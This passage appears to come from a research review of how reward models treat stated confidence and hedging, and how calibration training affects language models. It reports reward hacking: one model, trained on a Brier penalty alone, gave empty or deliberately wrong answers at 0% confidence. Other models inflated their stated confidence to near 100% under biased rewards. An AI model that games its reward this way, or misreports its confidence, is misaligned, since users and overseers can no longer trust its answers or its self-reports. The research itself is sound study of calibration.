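Leng and colleagues tested for this preference with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They worked in three steps:

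1. Add an instruction that asks for a response and then for confidence in its "accuracy or helpfulness", from 0 to 10.
2. Append a line such as "Confidence: 2" to each response, with a random whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.
3. Have the reward model score both versions, and count how often each one wins.

| Responses compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Better against worse, no instruction or numbers | The better response usually wins |
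| Better with a low number against worse with a high number | The worse response wins much more often than before |
| Better response, high number against low | The high number is clearly ahead |
| Worse response, high number against low | The high number is clearly ahead |

Leng and colleagues present the counts as bar charts and describe only their direction in the text. The main test used ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and the DPO-trained version of Tulu 2 7B, whose probabilities can serve as scores. An appendix covers other models, bringing the total to at least four. All of them favored high numbers, though by different amounts. The preference was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction and only appended the numbers.

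Some of the four conditions are better evidence of a bias than others. A good response deserves high confidence, so the third result could reflect sound judgment. The fourth is more suspicious, but the worse of two responses isn't always wrong. One of the losing responses gives sensible advice on how to clean a car, and a confidence of 9 might be appropriate for it.

The second condition is more informative. Suppose the better response is right and reports 15% confidence, while the worse one is wrong and reports 85%, using the midpoints of the two ranges. Both reports have a Brier score of 0.85², or about 0.72. The worse response was often preferred even though its confidence report gave no reason to favor it.

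The gap between the numbers also averages 70 percentage points, far more than any format effect. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn raised stated percentages by about 18 points, and starting the scale at 60 raised GPT-5.2's confidence by 8 or more. A confidence of 2 out of 10 at the end of a response implies that the answer is probably wrong. A reward model could penalize that heavily and still score 80% and 95% the same. The test therefore shows that reward models penalize very low confidence, but not that they reward the smaller inflation that a format produces.

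### Plain statements, emphasis and hedges

People and models express confidence more often in words than in numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on questions about capital cities. The responses used 30 phrases that language models often produce.

| Wording | Example | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
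| Phrase that strengthens | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| Phrase that weakens | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

Any comment on certainty lowers the reward model's score, and hedges lower it most. Strengthened answers scored 3.2 below plain ones, so the reward does not simply rise with confidence. By the formula that reward models are trained on, a plain statement with the average score would be preferred to an average strengthened one 96% of the time and to an average hedged one 99.7% of the time.

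A plain statement still sounds confident to a reader. The same researchers showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI system's answers and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. The participants relied on nearly 90% of the plain answers, about the same as for strengthened ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Rewarding plain statements can therefore make an assistant sound sure of everything, even if it never learns to write "I'm certain".

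A choice-then-confidence question requires the model to report some level of confidence, so a plain statement isn't an option. If the scores for phrases carry over to numbers, the relevant comparison is between the last two rows, where the stronger wording scores 2.7 higher. This would reconcile the two experiments, because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that don't mention confidence, but scores high confidence above low confidence when the answer has to include one or the other.

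### What the raters chose

A common explanation for overconfident assistants is that human raters reward confidence. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters prefer fluent, comprehensive answers and penalize "I don't know", so models learn to answer as if they know things they don't. The argument is philosophical and comes with no new data on raters.

*Relying on the Unreliable* counted strengthening and weakening phrases in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant used to train its reward model. Three contain human judgments, and the fourth is synthetic.

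| Phrases | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakening | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Phrases expressing certainty and phrases expressing uncertainty were both slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The common claim that raters favor certainty and disfavor uncertainty is therefore right only about uncertainty.

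Even the dislike of hedging in the training data was mild. If plain texts won 109 times for every 100 wins by hedged texts, the best-fitting difference in reward would be log(1.09), or about 0.09, but the reward model's difference was 5.9. The comparison is rough because a hedge makes up much of a one-line answer about a capital city but little of a long reply. Still, the reward model seems to have turned a slight tendency in that data into a strong one.

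The counts also don't control for answer quality, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being less accurate or less useful.

### Newer reward models

The OpenAssistant model is old, and newer reward models penalize hedging more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four recent reward models that were at or near the top of a public ranking. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K and two other sets. Each answer appeared once as "The answer is ..." and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table averages results across the four question sets. Its third column is the sum of the fourth column and the average accuracy loss that the paper reports.

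| Reward model | Wrong answer: direct beats hedged | Right beats wrong, both direct | Right but hedged beats wrong but direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 66% | 50% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 95% | 59% | 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 87% | 76% | 53% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74% | 75% | 52% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 95% | 73% | 46% |

One short hedge lowered accuracy by 23 to 31 points in the four newer models and by 9 in the old one. Wrong answers should score higher with a hedge than without, but every model usually scored the direct version higher. Within individual question sets, the only exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged version of wrong answers higher 63% of the time.

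Fein and colleagues also ran a test closer to the choice-then-confidence format, appending "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. They avoided numbers because some models favored particular ones. They then correlated the label that scored highest on each question with whether the reward model picked the right answer to it. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 for the larger Skywork-Qwen model, 0.07 for the smaller one, and zero for DeBERTa.

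In most of the newer models, the favored label depends at least slightly on whether the model can answer the question. Skywork-Llama-8B did best on this test although it is among the models that penalize hedging words most, so that penalty is a poor guide to how a reward model treats an explicit rating. But the correlation doesn't show whether a model favors one label overall. A model could score "high" above "low" on nearly every question and still show a correlation of 0.35.

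### A preference with no matching data

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets typically contain neither requests for a confidence score nor responses that include one. Raters have therefore rarely, if ever, compared "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2", so the reward models must have generalized their preference from something else.

Reward models may prefer high confidence scores because human raters mildly dislike hedges, and the models extend that dislike to numbers that mean the same thing. The preference may also come from the ordinary text on which the underlying language models were trained, where a low score beside a piece of writing usually means that the writing is bad. The instruction Leng and colleagues used makes it easy to read the score this way because it mentions "accuracy or helpfulness", and a helpfulness score of 2 out of 10 is a bad review. The preference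 weakened without the instruction, which is consistent with both explanations. No experiment has distinguished between them.

If the data contain almost no numerical reports of confidence, raters can't have rewarded inflated ones often. The question's format could still influence training if developers asked for confidence during reinforcement learning, when the reward model would score such numbers for the first time.

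### When confidence is the only clue

Graders disfavor hedging, possibly because confidence is a useful clue when they can't check the answer. This explanation is an inference, not a finding of these papers. In the outputs of nine models from 2023, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that 53% of answers with strengthening phrases were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones.

If a grader compares one confident answer with one hedged answer, drawn independently, the chance that only the confident answer is right is 0.53 × 0.68, or 36%. The chance that only the hedged answer is right is 0.47 × 0.32, or 15%. When exactly one is right, it is the confident one 71% of the time, so a grader who knows nothing about the subject does well to choose the confident answer.

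A reward model fitted to those choices would score confident wording higher by log(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9. The assistant could then gain 0.9 by dropping the hedge from any answer, right or wrong. In the same outputs, 20% of answers had strengthening phrases and 14% had hedges. If training made all the hedged answers confident, the accuracy of confident answers would fall from 53% to 44%. Confident wording would then be a much less useful clue to whether an answer is correct, because the assistant had learned to produce it.

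This explanation holds even if raters know every answer, because they would still pick the confident reply in the 71% of these pairs where it was right. A reward model that can't verify the answers can learn only from the wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that features such as length and confidence partly indicate quality, and that preference data alone can't establish which features a reward should depend on.

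People who can't check an answer behave in much the same way. In a second version of the game about capital cities, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. In the early rounds of one condition, 66% of the confident answers were right. Participants relied on 81% of all the confident answers and 73% of the wrong ones. The researchers call this overreliance, but a participant with no other information would have scored best by relying on every confident answer, gaining an average of 0.32 points per answer.

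### How well the explanation fits

If graders use confidence only as a substitute for knowledge, they should prefer hedged wording when they have reason to think an answer is wrong. Results from Fein and colleagues allow a partial test, because they separate the questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer above a wrong one from those on which it ranked the wrong answer higher. In the second group, hedging the right answer should raise its score, since the model's ranking implies that this answer is wrong.

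| Reward models | Direct beats hedged, right answer ranked first | Direct beats hedged, right answer ranked below a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Four newer models, average | 97% | 88% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 70% | 54% |

The preference weakened but did not reverse. In the newer models, it is mostly a fixed penalty on hedging, whatever the answer. This fits the second half of the explanation, that the assistant gains by sounding confident even when it is wrong, but it doesn't establish the first half, because a fixed penalty could have other causes.

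The explanation also implies that wording should affect weaker graders more. The three Skywork models, which share a training procedure but have different base models, fit this pattern. The hedge lowered accuracy by 31 points in the least accurate model, 27 in the next and 23 in the most accurate. But this is a sample of only three, and a fixed penalty for hedging would also lower accuracy most in whichever model had the smallest gaps between its scores for right and wrong answers. DeBERTa does not fit the pattern, because it picked right answers no better than chance and its accuracy fell the least, but it also differs from the other models in age and design.

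Another result suggests that the penalty doesn't make today's reward models more accurate. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The penalty for a hedge fell to between −4 and +2 points, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer and broader test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. If hedging were still a useful sign of a poor answer, removing that direction should have lowered accuracy. Hedging may have been a useful sign in the training data but not on this test.

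A strong penalty in such tests also doesn't always lead to higher confidence in training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and the small model's stated confidence did not change. Confidence rose only when they added a penalty for long responses, and accuracy on trivia questions then fell. They conclude that the length penalty redirected the training toward confidence. The length penalty may also have discouraged hedges directly, since hedges make responses longer. At the milder of their two settings, a ten-token hedge reduced the reward by 0.4.

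There is much less evidence from human raters. There seems to be no published experiment in which raters compare answers that differ only in stated confidence, whether in words or numbers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, and recommends letting them answer "unsure" or "cannot judge". That option would also help test whether raters prefer confident answers because they can't check them. If so, the preference should shrink when raters may decline to judge, and shrink further when they have the time and means to look up the answer.

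## Rewards that pay for stated confidence, and what training on them did

Leng and colleagues tested the effect of training in which models give confidence ratings and a biased reward model scores them. Other researchers have trained models on rewards under which honest reports score highest. These runs bear on the third link in the suspected chain. The result to expect from each run depends on what its reward favors and can be worked out with a little algebra.

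### Guessing and abstaining

The simplest reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so a model maximizes its reward by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine use this kind of grading. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

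Right-or-wrong grading rewards answering, whatever confidence the model states. As long as the grader accepts an answer with a number attached, "New York, 50%" and "New York, 100%" get the same reward, so stated confidence can drift up or down.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and announcing the threshold t in the instructions. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

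p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75% the formula gives 3 points. The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A threshold of 25% makes a blind guess among four options worthless, because the penalty is 1/3 and 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0. With k options, the penalty that cancels guessing is 1/(k − 1).

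Researchers can also use announced thresholds to measure a model's confidence without asking for it. A model that answers a question when t is 60% but abstains when t is 80% is acting as if its confidence lies between the two. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing models by comparing their accuracy and error rates across thresholds. Measuring confidence this way would avoid the clustering of reports on round numbers, but the threshold is itself a number in the prompt and could have its own framing effects.

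### A penalty on the stated number

Suppose instead that the reward is only a Brier penalty on the chosen answer. If the answer is right with probability p and the model reports p honestly, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Under the Brier score, a model does best by reporting its true confidence in whatever answer it gives, but it has no reason to choose a good answer. If it reports its true confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.25, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.09. But an answer with a 10% chance also gets 0.09, and an answer that the model knows to be wrong gets no penalty if it reports 0%. A model asked whether Rome or New York is farther south could reply "Oslo, 0%" and get a perfect score.

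The range of the confidence scale affects this loophole, so it can change which answers training favors as well as which confidences the model can report. With four options and a scale that starts at 25%, the chance level, a knowingly wrong answer receives a penalty of at least 0.25², or 0.0625. That is still smaller than the expected penalty for an honest answer, unless the honest answer is at least 93% likely to be right. With two options and a scale that starts at 50%, the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 0.5², or 0.25. This is the highest expected penalty an honest answer can receive, so the model gains nothing by being wrong on purpose.

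A more general solution is to add 1 point for a right answer. The expected reward for an honest report is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward always increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and rating it honestly. A smaller bonus would not be enough. With a bonus of half a point, the expected reward would be p² − p/2, which is negative for any p below 50%, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer and state 0% confidence in it.

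The log score, the proper scoring rule used to train base models, can also be applied to a stated confidence q. The penalty is then −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Because this penalty has no upper limit, no fixed bonus for right answers can ensure that an honest answer always has a higher expected reward than a wrong answer given with 0% confidence. With a bonus of 1 point, the honest answer has the higher expected reward only if it is more than about 65% likely to be right. The table compares the expected rewards.

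| Reward | Honest answer, 25% likely | Honest answer, 60% likely | Honest answer, 95% likely | Knowingly wrong answer, lowest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, 0–100% | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Brier penalty, four options, 25–100% | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Brier penalty, two options, 50–100% | not possible | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 1 point if right, Brier penalty, 0–100% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0 |
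| 1 point if right, log penalty, 0–100% | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.75 | 0 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proved that a bonus of 1 point is enough for the Brier score and that no finite bonus is enough for the log score. When a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to exploit the loophole by giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which resulted in perfect calibration and 0% accuracy.

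In a second test, models saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the log penalty and the bonus gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier penalty and the bonus predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. The prompt told both models that they could give the invalid answer if they were really unsure, which made the loophole easy to find. On ordinary questions, the log version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%).

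### Two corrections to a biased reward

Rewards of this kind need a correct answer to check against, which most preference data lack. Leng and colleagues designed two corrections that work without one.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers took roughly 2,500 preference pairs from each of 12 public datasets and, as in their test of reward models, made two copies of each response, one with a high confidence number (7 to 10) and one with a low one (0 to 3). They then trained an existing reward model further to minimize

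loss = −log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score the better response higher when its stated confidence is high, and the second trains it to score the worse response higher when its stated confidence is low. Each response appears with both high and low confidence, so neither level has an overall advantage.

Suppose the reward model can't determine with certainty which of two responses was better, and let c be the probability that a given response was. The loss is lowest when a high number raises that response's score by log(c/(1 − c)) compared with a low number, which is 0.41 if c is 60%. An honest report would then be 6, but the training data contain no 4, 5 or 6 and never compare a 7 with a 10. PPO-M therefore rewards choosing the right end of the scale but not the right number. Also, c is the probability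 that a response is better than the one it was compared with, which may differ from the probability that it is correct.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores:

reward = r + w × (r − m) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the reward model's score for the response with its confidence rating removed, m is a running average of such scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Removing the rating keeps the reward model from directly giving higher scores to high confidence ratings.

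This reward is linear in s, so the best report is 100% if the response scores above average and 0% if it scores below. Suppose the model expects a 70% chance that its response scores 1 point above average and a 30% chance that it scores 1 point below. The expected adjustment is 2 × 0.4 × (s − 0.5), which is 0.16 for an honest report of 70% and 0.40 for a report of 100%, whereas the expected Brier penalty would be smallest at 70%.

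This seems to have happened in a variant of PPO-C in which Leng and colleagues kept m fixed at its starting value. Llama 3 8B's accuracy and ECE suggest that it ended up reporting nearly 100% confidence in its answers on GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, probably because training raised the scores until most responses scored above the fixed average. With a running average, roughly as many responses fall below m as above it, so the upward and downward pressures partly cancel.

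### Confidence questions with an ordinary reward model

Leng and colleagues trained each model on 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence rating. They also did a run that used the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. This run is the closest test of the suspected chain because it combines a choice-then-confidence format with a reward model that favors high confidence ratings.

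The table averages results over six question sets, with direct answers. The confidence columns again show the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest possible average confidence.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | ECE | Confidence | Mistral 7B: accuracy | ECE | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94.1% | 55.2% | 0.396 | 94.7% |
| PPO, no confidence questions | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95.2% | 55.7% | 0.401 | 95.8% |
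| PPO, confidence questions, ordinary reward model | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% | 55.4% | 0.411 | 96.5% |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 91.9% | 55.7% | 0.327 | 88.5% |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 86.9% | 55.1% | 0.353 | 90.5% |

Adding confidence questions to ordinary PPO raised Llama's estimated confidence from 95.2% to 99.7% without making it more accurate. The model must have reported 10 out of 10 almost every time. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six sets, so its ratings were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the model reasoned step by step, the same training raised the estimate from about 94% to 99%.

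Mistral's estimated confidence rose by less than a point. The researchers trained it with a fifth of Llama's learning rate and five times the penalty for moving away from its starting point, which should weaken any effect of the reward. They also used a different reward model, so these settings may not fully explain the small rise.

The runs with the ordinary reward model and the PPO-M reward model used the same prompts, so they can be compared directly. Estimated confidence was about 8 points higher with the ordinary reward model in both Llama and Mistral. Together with the reward models' preference for high numbers, this is good evidence that the second and third links can work in practice, with a biased reward model raising the confidence that models are prompted to state during training.

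Every run used the same format, so the experiment can't show whether a different format would have led to less inflation. The models already reported high confidence before PPO, so no reward could have raised it much. The paper gives one result per run, so small differences such as Mistral's could be due to chance.

### Lower numbers or better judgment

PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced ECE, but mostly by lowering the confidence ratings. Llama's AUROC averaged 0.56 after PPO-M, compared with 0.55 after instruction tuning alone. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary PPO model tended to give a rating of 10, and the PPO-M model tended to give 9. If Llama had kept its PPO-M accuracy but always reported 9, its average ECE would have been 0.356, slightly better than the 0.375 it got. One would expect this from a reward that never compares nearby ratings.

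Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, tested both corrections on trivia questions and found little benefit. ECE was 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, compared with 0.346 for their untrained Llama 3 8B. AUROC was 0.53 for PPO-M and 0.54 for PPO-C. For both, accuracy plus ECE is about 90%, so these models too seem to have reported a confidence close to 9 for most answers.

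The corrections were also fragile. When Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model on both the ordinary preference loss and the new one, the assistant's estimated confidence returned to about 99%. Combining PPO-M and PPO-C gave an average ECE of 0.436, worse than either method alone and slightly worse than before PPO.

Their DPO variant, which adds the two comparisons from PPO-M to the ordinary DPO loss, did better. The researchers took models already trained with DPO and continued training them with either this loss or ordinary DPO, using the same pairs for both. The results are again averages over the six sets, with direct answers.

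| Training | Mistral 7B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO model | 55.7% | 0.395 | 0.55 | 48.7% | 0.498 | 0.53 |
| More ordinary DPO | 56.4% | 0.325 | 0.54 | 49.0% | 0.488 | 0.54 |
| DPO with confidence comparisons | 56.4% | 0.264 | 0.61 | 49.6% | 0.329 | 0.58 |

The confidence comparisons improved AUROC as well as ECE, so the models' stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Lower confidence still hurt calibration on easy questions. On SciQ, where Mistral got 89% right, its ECE was 0.097 with the comparisons and 0.015 with additional ordinary DPO training, probably because the comparisons had made it underconfident.

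Preference training does not seem to always inflate confidence. In the row for more ordinary DPO, the training used no confidence ratings, yet it reduced Mistral's ECE by 7 points while accuracy rose by less than 1. The effect on stated confidence evidently depends on the data.

### Training with proper scoring rules

When correct answers are available, a proper scoring rule can reward the exact confidence number a model reports. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score on trivia questions. The model wrote an answer, which they held fixed, and training changed only how it chose a confidence from 0 to 10, so the reward couldn't teach it to give wrong answers on purpose.

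The log score punishes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, reporting 10 instead of 7 raises the expected penalty from 0.61 to 2.07 under the log score, but only from 0.21 to 0.30 under the Brier score. (The log penalty is finite because the researchers treat 100% as 99.9%.)

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
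|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every model. Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, this training greatly improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B, a separate classifier trained on the model's internal activity had about the same ECE (0.019) and a somewhat lower AUROC (0.82). The model's internal activity therefore already contained information about whether its answers were right, and training taught the model to report it.

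Damani and colleagues trained a model's answers and stated confidence together. The reward was 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and gave a confidence from 0 to 1.

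On questions with both paragraphs present, this model was right 62.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. A copy trained on right-or-wrong grading was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. But the researchers also asked the two models for confidence in different ways. For the copy, they added a sentence saying that thinking time had ended and had the model complete it with a number from 0 to 100. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompt, they tested each model with and without the analysis of uncertainty.

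| Training reward | Analysis before the rating | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, average of six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier penalty | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier penalty | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The analysis reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 3 to 7 points, and changing the training reward reduced it by 18 to 31, so training had a much larger effect than format.

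The prompt matters more for another of the paper's conclusions, that right-or-wrong training harms calibration on new kinds of questions. On the six other sets, ECE was 0.40 for the base model and 0.46 after right-or-wrong training, while accuracy hardly changed. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an estimated confidence of 93% before training and 100% after, but only 92% when the trained model wrote the analysis first. The apparent rise may therefore come from how the researchers asked for the number. For two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, ECE on the six sets barely changed after right-or-wrong training.

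Damani and colleagues also tried giving 1 point for a right answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for an error. This is equivalent to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose with t at 50%, since under both, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. It teaches a model to judge whether its chance is above 50%, but not whether to report 60% or 90%. When the researchers told the trained model not to abstain, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, a small improvement on 0.37.

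In another run, Damani and colleagues started from the model trained on right-or-wrong grading and applied the Brier penalty only to the analysis and the rating. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, which is what the model would have got by always reporting 62%. It seems to have learned little more than its own average accuracy. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got a much better AUROC by training only the rating, so the method can work. Damani and colleagues suspect that the earlier right-or-wrong training made it harder for the model to learn about its uncertainty.

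On HotpotQA, adding the Brier penalty to right-or-wrong training reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in the newer Qwen3 8B. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the same reward of correctness minus the Brier score, but uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Transfer to other question formats

Both teams trained models on questions with free-text answers, then tested them on multiple choice and other formats. The next table shows the results for the models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA.

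| Test questions | Format | Share right after Brier training | ECE, base model | ECE, right-or-wrong training | ECE, Brier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Free text | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Free text | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | Free text | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school math) | Free text | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
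| GPQA (graduate science) | Multiple choice | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Multiple choice | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Calibration improved greatly on hard questions in both formats, but not on easy ones. On CommonsenseQA, the base model was almost perfectly calibrated and the Brier-trained model was worse by 30 points. The Brier-trained model got 91% of the answers right, so it could be overconfident by at most 9 points and must have been underconfident, with an average confidence of around 61%. Its AUROC was still the best of the three, at 0.73.

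By the same arithmetic, if the model was overconfident wherever it got fewer than half the answers right, its average confidence was between about 46% and 67% on all six sets, while its accuracy ranged from 12% to 91%. This suggests that it had learned a level of confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it too little for new ones. Right-or-wrong training, by contrast, had left the model reporting close to 100% everywhere, which happens to suit easy questions.

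Bani-Harouni and colleagues found the same pattern after training on trivia. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, about half of which Llama 3 8B answers correctly, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed about the same (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The trained model got 72% of the CommonsenseQA answers right, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.284, which means that some of the error must be underconfidence, and probably most of it.

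The gains follow the difficulty of the questions more closely than their format. Results improved on GPQA and MedQA, which are hard and multiple-choice, but not on GSM8K, which is easy and free-text. They therefore don't show that multiple choice itself is an obstacle. Neither team asked the same questions in both formats, which would have separated the effect of format from that of difficulty.

Training on single-answer trivia carried over fairly well to questions with several right answers. When Llama 3 8B listed all the answers it could think of and rated each one, its ECE was 0.532 without this training and 0.178 with it. Training directly on such lists lowered it to about 0.1.

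Confidence in rival answers was harder to make consistent. When Damani and colleagues asked the same question many times, the Brier-trained model's confidences in its different answers summed to about 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they summed to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than after training that rewarded only correctness.

Training can also tie a model to an answer format. After a short round of instruction tuning followed by Brier training on math, one model often reached the right answer to a non-math question in its reasoning but then wrote an arbitrary number in the answer field. Telling it in the prompt not to put numbers there without a reason raised its accuracy on non-math subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

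Neither team tested its trained models on a different numerical scale. Training with a proper scoring rule gives each number a definite meaning, which should remove the ambiguity that arises when a scale starts at 60. But a model could learn that meaning only for the scale used in training, and misreport its confidence when someone asks for a percentage from 50% to 100%.
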